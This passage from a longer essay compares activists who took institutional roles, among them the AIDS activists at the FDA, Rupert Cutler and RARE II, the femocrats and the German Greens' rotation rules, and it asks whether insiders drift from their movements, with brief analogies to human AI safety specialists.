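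The first drug to go through the new procedure was Hoffmann-La Roche's ddC, which an advisory panel endorsed for use with AZT by eight votes to three. One activist on the panel saw no evidence that ddC was safe and effective, according to his account of the vote, published by the Treatment Action Group. But he had met other activists in a hotel room the night before and concluded that a community representative should follow the majority. His vote therefore did not show that he disagreed with the movement.

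### Three trials and a letter about saquinavir

Between 1992 and 1993 the results of three large trials showed how well CD4 counts had predicted what happened to patients.

| Trial | Treatments compared | CD4 counts | Patients' health |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTG 116B/117 | Switching to ddI, or staying on AZT | Rose by about 15 on ddI, fell on AZT | Modestly better on ddI |
| Concorde | AZT before symptoms, or only after them | Higher with early AZT | Alive after three years: 92% with early AZT, 93% with later AZT |
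| ACTG 155 | AZT with ddC, or either drug alone | Rose most on both drugs | Seriously ill or dead: 39% on both, 42% on AZT, 43% on ddC |

The differences in the last trial were small enough to be due to chance. CD4 counts had therefore been right once and misleading twice. When the lead investigator of ACTG 155 told a conference in Berlin that the combination had helped patients with higher counts, Barr shouted that she had staked her career on these drugs and he had staked his life.

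Harrington (1996), in *Access versus Answers*, says that this was when he and a few others lost faith in the way things were going. He adds that Roche never carried out the follow-up studies it had promised for ddC. In May 1994 an FDA panel considered another drug, d4T. The chair asked whether evidence was required, and an FDA official answered that it was not, though it was allowed. Gregg Gonsalves of TAG sat on the panel and could not in good conscience vote for approval, whereas the activist on the ddC panel two years earlier had gone along with the majority.

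Roche was by then preparing to seek accelerated approval for saquinavir, the first of the protease inhibitors, which attack a different part of the virus from AZT. Roche's main evidence was a six-month trial. According to POZ's *Protease Inhibited*, about 200 people took the drug and their CD4 counts rose by 25 to 50. On 16 June 1994 TAG and three other AIDS organizations asked the FDA not to invite the application yet. Treatment Action Group's *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* (1994) argued that Roche's planned follow-up trials were too small, and that approval would set a low standard for every later protease inhibitor. It also argued that researchers would feel obliged to compare later drugs with saquinavir, even though nobody knew whether it helped.

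The activists cared so much about trial size because a small trial can miss a real reduction in deaths. Suppose a drug cuts deaths over six months from 8.4% to 4.8%. In a trial with 545 patients in each group, that difference is 2.4 times its standard error, and a drug with no effect would show a difference that large less than 2% of the time. With 100 patients in each group, as in the saquinavir trial, the difference is barely one standard error, and a drug with no effect would show it about 30% of the time. Trials of healthier patients have to be larger still because fewer of them die.

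TAG proposed a trial that would give either saquinavir or a placebo to anyone with HIV and a CD4 count below 500, while letting everybody take any older drugs they wished. Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty* described a trial of 18,000 people lasting two to five years. Six years earlier, many of the same activists had wanted the government to declare placebo trials unethical. The new design partly met that objection, since nobody would have to go without treatment.

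Staley wrote in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, that no AIDS activist had ever before said "not so fast" about a drug. Roche faxed the letter to activist groups around the country, and Project Inform organized a statement defending accelerated approval. More than forty groups gave their views at an FDA hearing in September 1994, where TAG was clearly in the minority. TAG said it wanted to save accelerated approval by making companies keep their promises. Harrington's *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for Invirase Brand Saquinavir* (1995) lists the conditions on which TAG would support a protease inhibitor, including an adequate safety record, an early access programme, and trials already under way that were likely to show whether the drug prolonged life.

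### Had the insiders learned something?

Harrington attributed his change of mind to the trials and a broken promise, and the timing fits. He and his colleagues had worked closely with officials since 1990, but they did not campaign against an early approval until 1994, after the results came in. An AI safety insider who began to doubt reporting rules would find it harder to point to anything like the Concorde trial.

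The case that TAG's members changed their minds because of what they learned is weaker because other activists had the same information and did not change theirs. Activists at Project Inform and ACT UP/Golden Gate knew the trials as well as TAG did, and some of them also had seats on federal committees. They pointed out that patients in the Concorde trial had taken twice the dose of AZT that had since become standard, and that 282 of the 872 people assigned to wait had started AZT before they had symptoms, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect. These objections were sound, and TAG's members were not obviously better at statistics than the people who made them.

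The two camps seem to have differed over how much delay they would accept in return for a clearer answer, and each claimed to speak for the movement's base. Lein, by then at Project Inform, answered hotline calls from people who wanted the drugs. She thought TAG had lost touch with patients, though many of its members had HIV themselves. Harrington replied that the people who spoke at FDA hearings had good doctors and the latest information, while most people with HIV had neither and did not want to take toxic drugs on a guess.

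Barr's 1991 warning suggests that some of this difference existed before the disappointing results. The New Yorkers had worried about data all along, and the trials may have led them to campaign about it. Epstein also records a change in what activists expected for themselves. Moisés Agosto, who worked with TAG, said that many had joined in the 1980s believing that activism would save their own lives. Someone who no longer believes that has less reason to want any drug immediately and more reason to want trials that will help people later.

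Socialization is harder to rule out as an explanation for the activists' view of placebos. They adopted it from statisticians they liked and admired, before any trial result had pushed them toward it. Because Byar's argument was good, being persuaded by it would have looked the same as being socialized. Michelle Roland, an activist in San Francisco, saw colleagues "get seduced by the knowledge" and end up making very conservative arguments. John Phair, a senior ACTG researcher, valued the activists because they knew which trials patients would accept, but he noticed that the most sophisticated of them sometimes forgot to ask patients.

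The saquinavir letter, though, is poor evidence that government had won the activists over, because TAG was asking the FDA's leaders to slow down accelerated approval, which those leaders had championed. Kessler (1994), in *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture*, called the activists' request not to approve a drug "an extraordinary plea". The statisticians are more likely to have changed TAG's outlook.

Critics who said TAG had been co-opted could point to the small donation it accepted from the maker of AZT. But TAG threatened Roche with a boycott in 1993 and opposed its application a year later, which is evidence that the industry had not absorbed it. TAG's opposition to government scientists did soften. ACT UP had accused them of genocide, but by the mid-1990s Gonsalves spoke of a new respect for them.

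Garance Franke-Ruta, a TAG member who had joined ACT UP at 17, made a subtler form of the charge. She said that people who do not know what is possible can sometimes do the impossible, and that learning more had in some ways reduced what the activists could ask for. Her remark fits learning and co-optation equally well, because the activists had become more modest by gaining accurate knowledge of what researchers could do.

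Class and gender explain the first quarrel much better than the second. In one survey of 413 ACT UP members in New York, 80% were men, 78% were white and 35% had done at least some postgraduate study. The base was fairly privileged, but those who became experts were more so. Epstein thinks that education, race and sex affected who felt able to take on a stack of scientific papers, and the experts' use of acronyms in meetings made it harder for others to follow. These differences explain why the women's demands came second and why the women would have lost less from a moratorium on meetings. They do not explain the dispute over saquinavir, because one of TAG's critics, ACT UP/Golden Gate, was also founded mostly by gay white men.

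### What the later drug results settle

The companies ran no trial as large as TAG had proposed, but the campaign changed their plans. Roche doubled one of its main saquinavir trials from 1,500 people to 3,000. Abbott tested its protease inhibitor, ritonavir, in 1,090 people with AIDS and used TAG's idea of letting everyone in the trial take older drugs. In February 1996 it reported that 4.8% of the patients on ritonavir had died, compared with 8.4% of those on placebo. The FDA gave ritonavir full approval within days.

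Harrington counts this as at least a qualified success for TAG, and the trial shows that a placebo-controlled study could give a clear answer without keeping patients from other treatment. Because the patients were very sick, it took only about six months and a small fraction of 18,000 people. TAG's critics could fairly say that TAG had asked for a much larger and slower trial than the one that worked.

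Surrogate markers proved more reliable for the new drugs than for the old ones. The FDA had given saquinavir accelerated approval in late 1995, and in May 1996 Roche reported that combining it with an older drug prolonged the lives of people with advanced disease. A third protease inhibitor, indinavir, won accelerated approval on blood tests alone, 42 days after its maker applied. Opponents of delay had been right that these drugs were worth having early.

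They had been less right about how much anyone knew about the drug. In October 1994, Mike Barr wrote in *POZ Insider* that TAG had warned that Roche had not found the best dose. According to POZ's *Roche Trap*, Harrington later charged that the approved dose was too low and could quickly make the virus resistant, perhaps to better protease inhibitors as well. He also accused Roche of knowing this when the FDA approved the drug. By this account, CD4 counts had correctly identified a useful drug, but patients were taking too little of it.

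Harrington also cited later results against his former colleagues in ACT UP. Some of them had wanted to stop ACTG 076, which showed in 1994 that AZT reduced the share of babies born with the virus from more than a quarter to 8%. Stopping the trial would have been a grave mistake. The result does not refute the complaint that researchers had neglected the women themselves, and activists who made that complaint got the government to change its definition of AIDS.

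Nobody can tell from these results how many people would have died because of a delay in approving saquinavir, or how many a better-tested dose would have saved. Roche applied more than a year after TAG's letter, and the rival protease inhibitors arrived within months of the approval, so the choice the two camps fought over in 1994 never quite arose. Harrington was also a leading participant in the dispute, and he wrote his account of it in the spring of 1996, when the new drugs had been on sale for only a few months.

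## Environmentalists and feminists who joined governments

Environmentalists and feminists who took government jobs in the 1970s and 1980s had bosses, budgets and decisions to defend, unlike the AIDS activists on federal committees, who drew no government salary and could vote against the officials around them. Some ended up in public disputes with their old allies, while others served for decades and seem to have kept the views they arrived with.

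### A wilderness advocate in charge of the forests

In 1977 President Carter appointed Rupert Cutler Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, supervising the Forest Service. From 1965 to 1969 Cutler had been second in command at the Wilderness Society, which had led the campaign for the Wilderness Act of 1964. That law lets Congress designate federal land as wilderness, which rules out roads and logging.

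In Herland's *Interview with Rupert Cutler* (2014), an oral history, Cutler describes working at the Society when federal agencies were proposing boundaries for new wilderness areas. He would drive to a nearby town, call a likely sympathizer from a phone booth and ask to borrow a living room for a meeting. A dozen or so people would come, and he urged them to explore the land and draw their own boundaries. Nine times out of ten, he says, they found something to add. He and his director also persuaded the Interior Department's chief lawyer to change an "and" to an "or" in a draft regulation, so that areas smaller than 5,000 acres could qualify.

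The Forest Service first reviewed its roadless land between 1971 and 1973 and recommended little of it for wilderness. The Carter administration offered a second review, and the second Roadless Area Review and Evaluation (RARE II) began in June 1977. The U.S. Forest Service's *RARE II Final Environmental Statement* (1979) gives the outcome.

| Recommendation | Areas | Acres | Share of land |
|---|---|---|---|
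| Wilderness | 624 | 15,088,838 | 24.3% |
| Further planning | 314 | 10,796,508 | 17.4% |
| Other uses | 1,981 | 36,151,558 | 58.3% |
| Total | 2,919 | 62,036,904 | 100% |

The land in the last category became available for logging, grazing and road building in April 1979, although local plans could still keep parts of it undeveloped. For land in the "further planning" category, the decision was postponed.

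Officials had published ten options, ranging from no new wilderness to protecting all 62 million acres, and received more than 264,000 replies. Reasons for opening land outnumbered reasons for protecting it by about three to one. Planners therefore began by combining two options, one favouring timber and other products and the other favouring the finest wild areas. They then adjusted the list in stages, applying the criteria with the most public support, such as protecting jobs and energy supplies, late so that these would count for more. At the last stage, the regional foresters, the head of the Forest Service and representatives of the department settled the list.

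Cutler defended the result at a press conference on 16 April 1979, saying that the administration had included only 5% of the Overthrust Belt, a mineral-rich strip along the Rocky Mountains, because it did not want to interfere with exploration. Thirty-five years later he told Herland with pride that he had started RARE II and doubled the national forests' share of the wilderness system. The recommended 15 million acres would have doubled the 15.2 million acres of wilderness the national forests then had, but only Congress could designate them. His critics saw the recommendation as covering a quarter of the remaining roadless land.

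It is hard to tell whether Cutler's strategic views had changed because he left the Society eight years before he took office, and any change may have come in between. His duties had certainly changed. At the Society he had pushed agencies to add land to their proposals, whereas the Forest Service had a legal duty to supply timber and pasture as well as to protect wild places. He was still a member of the Wilderness Society and the Sierra Club in 2014, and had run another conservation group, Defenders of Wildlife, until 1990. He also complained that the Wilderness Society had become too focused on Washington and was neglecting local volunteers, and he thought that it had changed while he had not. But he gave the interview at a celebration of the Wilderness Act, so it is weak evidence of what he believed in 1979.

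In *Remembering Ecowarrior Dave Foreman, Part 1*, the Oregon activist Andy Kerr instead blames the civil servants, saying that the Forest Service had "rolled" the administration. The last stage of the process makes this plausible, since the foresters knew the land and had their own views about its purpose. An insider near the top of a department gives orders as well as taking them, and may lose control of the staff.

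### From RARE II to Earth First!

In April 1980, Dave Foreman and Howie Wolke decided to found Earth First!, which would demand wilderness status for all remaining wild public land and refuse to condemn sabotage that harmed no living thing. Foreman was about to leave his job as the Wilderness Society's Southwest representative. In *Earth First! A Founder's Story*, Wolke (2006) blames RARE II mostly on the conservation movement. He says its leaders had tried to look moderate by asking for less than half of the endangered land, partly to accommodate "friends in the Carter Administration".

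According to Wolke, those leaders asked for less than 31 million acres. That was at most about 16 million acres more than the department recommended, and at least 31 million less than Earth First! wanted. By this measure, Wolke and Foreman were further from their own movement's leaders than those leaders were from Cutler.

The two founders had reached the same position by different routes. Wolke had always opposed the moderate strategy, one of the few people in Wyoming who did. Foreman had helped design it, but he wrote in 1981 that "a major crack" in his moderation had appeared early in 1979, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *Earth First! 2, no. 3* (1982), so he changed his mind outside government.

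If Wolke is right, having "friends" in office made the movement's leaders outside government more cautious, much as Selznick's theory of co-optation predicts.

Earth First! had causes other than RARE II. Foreman had fallen out with the Wilderness Society's new executive director, and Wolke had left Friends of the Earth after it cut his funding of $60 a month. In the Rewilding Institute's *#58 Around the Campfire; Between the RAREs* (2014), Foreman recalls that the first review had already persuaded many activists that the Forest Service was not their friend, but that conservation groups kept supporting its policy of mixing wilderness with logging and grazing until Earth First! broke with that policy in 1980. The second review seems to have turned this existing distrust into a reason to leave.

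In *Earth First!*, Lee calls the group's creation partly a rational and strategic response to the failure of the traditional political system. But the courts, one part of that system, were working in the campaigners' favor. California sued the Forest Service over the review, and wilderness advocates joined the case in July 1979, according to the Oregon Encyclopedia. In January 1980, three months before the drive across New Mexico, a federal judge ruled that the government had not properly studied the effects of development. *Wilderness in the National Forests* reports that he barred the Forest Service from acting on its decisions for 46 areas in California until it did. An appeals court agreed in 1982.

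Earth First! also meant to help the groups its founders had left. Wolke says they wanted to make the Sierra Club's position look moderate so that the club could ask for more. In 1986 Brock Evans, a lobbyist for the Audubon Society, asked in The Nation's *Environmentalism Turns 16* how many acres Earth First! had saved lately, and Foreman replied by asking how many acres the established groups had given away.

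Wolke credits Earth First! with some of the later change in opinion. In 2001 the Clinton administration restricted road building and logging in nearly all the national forests' roadless areas, which few conservationists would have asked for in 1980. But in August 2026 the Department of Agriculture proposed removing that rule, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Roadless Areas*. Wilderness areas designated by Congress do not depend on the rule, so some of the land the moderates won is now safer than the land the bolder demand helped to protect.

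### Elizabeth Reid and the Australian femocrats

In April 1973 Gough Whitlam, Australia's new Labor prime minister, appointed Elizabeth Reid as his adviser on women's affairs, apparently the first such adviser to any head of government. Reid taught philosophy in Canberra and belonged to the women's liberation movement there. About 400 people had applied. Some women's liberation groups opposed the post, arguing that no woman chosen by men could speak for the movement.

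Reid travelled around the country to hear what women wanted and pressed the government on child care, refuges and health services. She led the Australian delegation to the United Nations women's conference in Mexico City in 1975. Much of the press ridiculed her, and the mockery grew after a rowdy conference on women and politics in Canberra that September. Whitlam's advisers wanted to move her from his private office into the public service. She refused and resigned in October, a few weeks before the governor-general dismissed Whitlam's government.

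Sara Dowse, who ran the women's affairs unit in the prime minister's department, succeeded her as the government's most prominent feminist. Dowse resigned in 1977, when the conservative government of Malcolm Fraser moved the unit to a less powerful department. Both women left over where in the government their work would be done, though the first left a friendly government and Dowse an unfriendly one. Neither seems to have given up her aims, but their departures are examples of attrition because each removed someone unwilling to accept the new terms.

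Australians came to call feminists in such posts "femocrats", short for feminist bureaucrats. The political scientist Marian Sawer showed in *Sisters in Suits* (1990) that the women's movement had helped organize their entry into government. The Women's Electoral Lobby, which feminists had founded in 1972 to question election candidates, promoted a plan for women's units across government, with a central unit close to the prime minister. Its members then took some of the jobs. From 1984 the federal government also published a budget statement in which departments had to explain how their spending affected women. Hester Eisenstein, an American feminist who had been a femocrat in the New South Wales state government, interviewed other femocrats for *Inside Agitators* (1996) and defended their strategy. Both authors sympathized with the femocrats.

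Reid's critics had asked whom such officials answered to, and the question persisted. Bereni and Revillard (2018) summarize the research on it in *Movement Institutions*. Femocrats answered first to the government, which could dismiss them. They also felt answerable to the women's movement, but no law or contract required this, and people in the movement repeatedly suspected them of putting the bureaucracy first. Anne Summers, who ran the federal women's office in the 1980s, said feminists in government had to choose between being mandarins and being missionaries. Colleagues trusted mandarins and suspected missionaries, while activists did the opposite.

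People also disagreed about who made up the movement. Aboriginal and migrant women objected that well-paid white graduates were speaking for them, and a femocrat could hardly satisfy every group at once. The AIDS activists in New York had split over similar differences. When an official and her critics disagree about which women she should answer to, she may seem to have drifted from the movement even if her views have not changed.

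Other femocrats rejected the idea that they had to choose. Banaszak describes a Dutch study by Joyce Outshoorn, who divided femocrats into career-minded professionals and allies of the movement. Several of her interviewees replied that they were part of the movement themselves.

### Feminists in the American civil service

Banaszak interviewed forty feminist activists who held senior jobs in the American federal government between the Kennedy and Clinton administrations. *The Unobtrusive Action of Femocrats* (Bereni 2011), a review of Banaszak's book, describes how they helped to build the National Organization for Women, the largest feminist organization of the period, after its creation in 1966. Many were lawyers, and they quietly encouraged and supported the first sex discrimination cases before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Activists usually enter government after a movement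 has grown strong, but these activists helped to build the movement from inside government.

These women were older, better educated and more often white and well-off than most feminists, and most called themselves liberal feminists. Most held moderate views, as their backgrounds might suggest, but about a third, some 13 women, said they sought radical change and saw the oppression of women as tied to class and race.

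The Reagan administration opposed much of what these women wanted, and some of them changed tactics in response. They temporarily dropped some causes and worked on subjects that political appointees watched less closely. In some cases they also gave outside feminist organizations arguments against policies that the women officially had to defend. Activists who saw only the dropped causes could have concluded that the women had given up, and the president's appointees could fairly have called them disloyal if they had found out about the arguments.

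Banaszak's interviews show that activists can serve for a long time in a large bureaucracy, even under a hostile president, without becoming conventional. The interviews cannot show how often commitment survives a government career, because she chose women who were active in the movement. A civil servant who had lost interest in feminism by 1975 would not have qualified.

### Offices that turn officials into feminists

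Bereni argues that Banaszak focused too much on individuals and overlooked the offices where some of them worked. She and Revillard found that government offices for women's rights in France could themselves produce feminists.

France's first women's policy office, an advisory committee on women's work, dates from 1965. In 1981 the Socialist president François Mitterrand made Yvette Roudy, who called herself a feminist, a full minister for women's rights. She staffed her ministry largely with activists, campaigned publicly for contraception, and fought colleagues over whether public health insurance should pay for abortions.

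From the 1990s, the ministry's permanent staff increasingly consisted of ordinary civil servants with no history of activism. Several of them learned about feminism at work and became feminists, and recruits who disliked the office's outlook usually transferred elsewhere, so the staff became more feminist on average. Meanwhile, recruits with an activist past often came to rely more on expertise and less on ideology, which resembles the drift that movements worry about.

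Both groups kept their feminist beliefs after they moved to other parts of the administration, whereas the foremen in Lieberman's study mostly went back to their old opinions when they lost their posts. One possible reason is that the foremen rejoined the workers' side in disputes with management, while a former women's rights official could remain a feminist in any ministry. Another is that the officials most willing to talk to researchers were those who still cared about feminism.

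The offices also took up causes that feminists outside government had neglected. Officials were discussing quotas for women on electoral lists in the mid-1970s, when most radical groups had little interest in them. In the 1980s, when the street movement was shrinking, the ministry funded feminist associations and brought their leaders together several times a year. After France passed laws on equal political representation in 1999 and 2000, most outside groups turned to other issues, while officials campaigned for the laws that extended them. In these periods officials and the movement differed partly because the movement was doing less.

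Bereni and Revillard attribute this to the offices' close ties with feminist groups and to their low status, which spared them close supervision. They do not claim that all women's offices work this way. Some have acted against feminist goals, and Australia's women's movement, which had depended heavily on such institutions, suffered cutbacks by the mid-2000s. An association that depends on a ministry's grants may also hesitate to criticize the ministry, though the French study does not measure this.

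### Brazil's health ministry

Abers and Tatagiba studied institutional activism by feminists in the women's health section of Brazil's health ministry, whose work they describe as a craft. These officials looked for openings in rigid procedures, tried small changes and solved the problems that followed, often under political pressure. Contacts in the movement gave them ideas and support, but could also make their work harder.

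In 2011, President Dilma Rousseff's government launched the Stork Network, a programme of pregnancy and childbirth care. Feminist groups outside government attacked it for reducing women's health to motherhood. Officials inside used it to promote less medicalized births, which activists had long wanted. The government had decided what it would pay for, and the two sides disagreed over whether to use the programme.

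Rich's *State-Sponsored Activism* describes how Brazil's AIDS officials funded the movement outside government. The officials depended on governors and mayors to run their programmes, and religious conservatives in Congress opposed them. To gain allies, the officials funded local groups to work on AIDS, invited them into policy discussions and paid for most of the movement's national meetings. The number of groups rose from about a dozen to more than a thousand.

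Many of the new groups ran services and had little interest in politics. The older activists feared that these groups would weaken the movement in its talks with government, so they brought them into a national federation and trained them to lobby. Rich finds that the movement continued to make its own demands, file lawsuits and take complaints to the press. The officials had good reason to tolerate this because they could use the pressure against their opponents in government.

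### What seems to separate the cases

| Case | Insiders' rank | Ties outside | Government | Protest outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutler, 1977–79 | Senior appointee | Past employment, friends | Friendly | Restrained, then lawsuits |
| Reid, 1973–75 | Personal adviser | Active but contested | Friendly | Continued |
| American feminists | Senior career staff | Close | Varied | Continued |
| French women's offices | Minister to junior staff | Close, with grants | Mostly tolerant | Weak in the 1980s |
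| Brazil's AIDS officials | National officials | Close, with grants | Divided | Continued |

The official purpose of an insider's post may matter more than its rank. High rank does make a break with the movement more visible. Cutler had to defend the administration's decision in public, while a mid-level civil service lawyer could keep quiet about a policy she disliked. But Roudy outranked both Cutler and Reid and remained a combative feminist. Her ministry existed to advance women's rights, whereas Cutler also had to answer for timber and minerals. An AI safety specialist's position is closer to Roudy's if their office exists to test dangerous systems, and closer to Cutler's if it must also promote the industry.

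In the American, French and Brazilian cases, officials who kept close ties outside government tended to stay committed. It is unclear whether the ties sustained their commitment, since committed officials are also more likely to stay in touch. Ties can also moderate the movement's demands. Wilderness leaders appear to have asked for less because they had friends in office.

Advocates in government can break with their movement even when the government is friendly. RARE II and Reid's resignation both happened under governments that had deliberately appointed activists. Members of a movement expect more from such a government and may blame their own people when it disappoints them. Under Reagan, feminists outside government had little reason to blame insiders for the administration's policies. But friendly governments also have the most to give, and a movement with insiders only under hostile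 ones would win little.

The ability to protest seems to protect a movement even when its insiders compromise. In the RARE II case, a lawsuit achieved for parts of California what friends in the administration had not. In *Strategic Tradeoffs*, Davidson (2018) found that the COC, the main Dutch gay and lesbian organization, accepted tradeoffs and changed while working with government from 1986 to 1994, but was not co-opted under any of the definitions he tested. Scholars have used "co-optation" to mean a change of tactics, a change of goals, a loss of radicalism, a turn to providing services or a failure to win anything, so an organization's critics and defenders can both be right about whether it was co-opted.

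These comparisons are suggestive at best. Four conditions with only two values each would make sixteen combinations, and the table has five rows.

Published cases also overstate how often breaks occur, because historians tend to write about the dramatic ones. Suppose 200 activists enter government and 20 break publicly with their movement. If researchers write about 15 of those 20 and only 10 of the other 180, breaks make up 60% of the published cases but only 10% of all cases. Banaszak's study has the opposite bias, and combining the two kinds of study does not show how often breaks occur.

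David Hawkins had an undramatic career in the Carter years. A lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, he ran the Environmental Protection Agency's air pollution programme while Cutler was supervising the forests. He went back to the Council when Carter left office.

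## How the German Greens and American conservative lawyers tried to prevent drift

Cutler, Reid and the American feminists entered government without rules from their movements about how to behave there. The West German Greens and American conservative lawyers expected their people to change in office and tried to prevent it. The Greens, a party that grew out of the peace, environmental and women's movements, made rules about how long their members of parliament could serve and whom they had to obey. The conservative lawyers had watched Republican presidents appoint judges who later voted with liberals, so they concentrated on choosing the right people and giving them a circle of colleagues whose respect they would want to keep.

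### The Greens' rules of 1983

The Greens founded their national party in January 1980, and many members expected parliament to change their deputies as Michels thought office had changed the socialists. In January 1983, seven weeks before a federal election, a special conference in Sindelfingen adopted rules on deputies' pay, their replacement and their ties to the members, according to a list of party conferences from the party-affiliated Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung (2008). The Greens then won 5.6% of the vote and 28 seats in the Bundestag, the federal parliament.

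Green deputies could keep roughly a skilled worker's wage and had to give the rest of their salary to funds for environmental and social projects. Under the rotation rule, they had to resign after two years of the four-year term and hand their seats to the next people on the party's list. An "imperative mandate" required them to vote as party conferences had decided. The party also separated office from mandate, so members of parliament could not sit on its national executive.

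The pay limit and rotation were meant to stop deputies from depending on the job or settling into it. The imperative mandate was meant to make deputies vote as the members wished even if they had grown cautious. Separating party office from parliamentary seats gave the movement leaders whom parliament had not shaped.

The mandate was the weakest of these measures in law. Germany's constitution says that deputies represent the whole people and are not bound by instructions, so the party could do little to a disobedient deputy except refuse to nominate him again. The instructions also changed quickly. In December 1984 the delegates ruled out any federal coalition with the Social Democrats, and even support for a Social Democratic minority government. Six months later another conference declared everything from opposition to governing alone a legitimate option, so a deputy who had favored a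 coalition all along would no longer have been at odds with party policy.

### Two people for every seat

Christa Nickels, a nurse from a rural district near the Dutch border, entered the Bundestag in 1983 and gave up her seat under the rotation rule. In a public conversation reported in *Christa Nickels zu den grünen Anfängen im Kreis Heinsberg* (Vechtel, 2009), she recalled being attracted to the idea that people with ordinary jobs would hold power for a while and then take what they had learned back to ordinary life.

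Each deputy shared an office with a successor, and both worked in the parliamentary group and could vote in its meetings for the full four years. With two representatives from states where the party had won no seats, the group had 58 voting members for 28 seats. The arrangement reduced the loss of expertise, because a successor who took over in 1985 had already worked in the group for two years.

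The pairing worked only when the two people got on and agreed about politics, which Nickels says was rare. Often they did not work on the same subjects. Few deputies had a right to return to their old jobs, and Nickels had none at her hospital, so for many the obvious next step was a paid post in the party. The Greens called this *Querrotation*, or sideways rotation. The foremen whom Lieberman studied lost most of their new opinions when they went back to the shop floor. Most Green deputies had no such place to go back to, so rotation could hardly have had the same effect on them.

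Some Green deputies refused to give up their seats under the rotation rule. Petra Kelly, the party's best-known founder, kept hers. In 1986 a Green deputy in the Hesse state parliament refused to step down because his successor belonged to the party's fundamentalist wing and might have brought down its coalition with the Social Democrats, which had a narrow majority. Joschka Fischer obeyed the rule, left the Bundestag in 1985, and by the end of the year was environment minister in that same coalition. Rotation had taken one of the party's most pragmatic politicians out of opposition and freed him to join a government.

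Nickels called the system exhausting and expensive, and said every version of it had failed in practice. She also thought the money was well spent in the party's early years. While the sitting deputies were busy in parliament, the others worked outside it, and she helped organize a women's assembly of 1,000 people. The group's many parliamentary questions made ministries study subjects they had ignored, and the expert reports it commissioned helped new research institutes get started. These benefits came from having twice as many staff, and a party could get them without making anybody resign.

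In May 1986 delegates in Hanover abolished mid-term rotation for the Bundestag, so it operated for only one parliament, too short a time to show whether it kept deputies closer to the members. Rotation didn't prevent a split. Through the mid-1980s the fundamentalists Jutta Ditfurth and Rainer Trampert helped to lead the national executive, while the pragmatists were stronger in the parliamentary group.

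### Who may lead the party

The separation of office and mandate has lasted much longer than rotation, though the party has loosened it several times.

| Year | Who may sit on the national executive |
|---|---|
| 1983 | Nobody with a seat in parliament |
| 1994 | The ban also covers members of governments |
| 2003 | Legislators may hold up to a third of the places |
| 2026 | Legislators may hold up to half, with at most two from the Bundestag |

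Barring deputies from the party executive gave the party two leaderships, each with its own claim to speak for it. In December 1988 the whole executive resigned over financial irregularities in the renovation of a party building. After the western Greens lost their Bundestag seats in the December 1990 election, reformers at a party conference tried to let deputies serve on the executive but fell nine votes short of the two-thirds majority they needed. The same conference ended rotation for the executive, so its members could stand again. According to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, delegates kept the ban on deputies in 1994 and extended it to ministers.

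The next serious attempt to loosen the rule against holding both party office and a parliamentary seat came in 2002, when both party chairs won seats in the Bundestag. According to Jungle World, a left-wing weekly, a large majority of delegates approved the coalition agreement with the Social Democrats, but about a third refused to give up the rule, enough to block the change. The weekly mocked members for being easygoing about pacifism and nuclear power but stubborn about this rule. Both chairs had to step down from the party leadership. The following year, about two-thirds of the members who took part in a ballot voted for a compromise that let up to one-third of the party's executive board hold parliamentary seats.

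Even the weaker rule has been hard to keep. According to Bündnis 90/Die Grünen Brandenburg's *Trennung Amt und Mandat III* (2022), five of the six members of the executive held seats in the Bundestag after the 2021 election. The rules gave new ministers eight months to give up one of their posts but did not mention a grace period for ordinary deputies. One member, Hennecke, moved to restore a complete ban in *§17 Bundesvorstand (5), Amt und Mandat*.

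But in a ballot the leadership called in March 2026, 71.83% of the members who voted chose to let legislators fill half the executive, according to Bündnis 90/Die Grünen's *Abstimmungsergebnisse* (2026). Turnout was 35.25%, or 64,553 people, so about a quarter of all members voted for the change. Ministers and leaders of parliamentary groups still may not sit on the executive for longer than the eight-month transition. The change was part of a package of reforms, which the leadership introduced in Bündnis 90/Die Grünen's *Erneuerung, die uns stärker macht* (2026) by recalling the party's origins in social movements.

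In the same ballot, the party also strengthened softer forms of accountability, and it now relies less on keeping people out of posts. Members voted by 93.60% to require candidates for the executive to disclose all their paid and unpaid activities. They voted by 85.45% to create a members' council of 30 to 60 people, chosen by lot, to deliberate on questions that divide the party. The council can put motions to the party conference, and the executive must answer its recommendations in writing. The provision lapses unless a conference renews it by the end of 2031.

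Political scientists who study the Greens mostly conclude that the early rules changed how power worked without spreading it evenly. In *The Logics of Party Formation* (1989), Herbert Kitschelt compared the party with Belgium's ecological parties and did not find the closed oligarchy that Michels predicted. Power was scattered, and much of it was informal. Weak official leaders left room for people with time, staff or press coverage, whom members had not elected and could not vote out. In *Green Parties in Transition* (2008), Gene Frankland, Paul Lucardie and Benoît Rihoux found that Green parties in many countries had started with similar ideals and become more professional as they won seats and entered governments, while keeping some of their old rules. Parties without strong grassroots rules also became more professional, so the comparison cannot show how fast the Greens would have changed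 without theirs.

### Kosovo and the Bielefeld conference

The Greens entered the federal government for the first time in October 1998, with Fischer as foreign minister. On 24 March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its expulsion of Albanians from Kosovo. German aircraft took part in the attack, which the United Nations had not authorized. Many Greens had joined the party because they were pacifists, and on 13 May it held a special conference in Bielefeld solely on the war.

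Riot police guarded the hall, and opponents of the war threw a paint bomb that perforated Fischer's eardrum. In his speech, published in *The Kosovo War and the Greens* (Fischer 1999), he defended the operation and told the delegates that he would not carry out a resolution for an indefinite halt to the bombing. The delegates had more than a hundred motions before them, and Blätter's *Die grundsätzliche Orientierung am Pazifismus werden wir nicht aufgeben* (1999) reprints the two that reached the final vote.

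| Motion | Main demand | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| National executive | A temporary, unilateral pause in the bombing | 444 |
| Christian Ströbele, Claudia Roth and others | An immediate and unconditional end to the bombing | 318 |

The executive's motion won 58% of these votes. If 64 delegates had switched sides, the motion would have lost, and Fischer would have had to defy his party or leave the government. But the vote did not measure support for the war, because delegates could not vote in the final round to continue the bombing without a pause. Some of the 444 who backed the motion may have disliked the bombing but cared more about staying in government.

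The winning motion backed Fischer's peace plan, but it also acknowledged that the humanitarian catastrophe had grown since the bombing began and said that the party had to judge its policy by results as well as intentions. It ruled out German participation in a ground war and rejected comparisons between the Yugoslav government and German fascism, although Fischer had invoked Auschwitz to justify the intervention. Ströbele's group agreed in rejecting such comparisons, and wrote that accepting military force as a last resort did not make anyone a warmonger.

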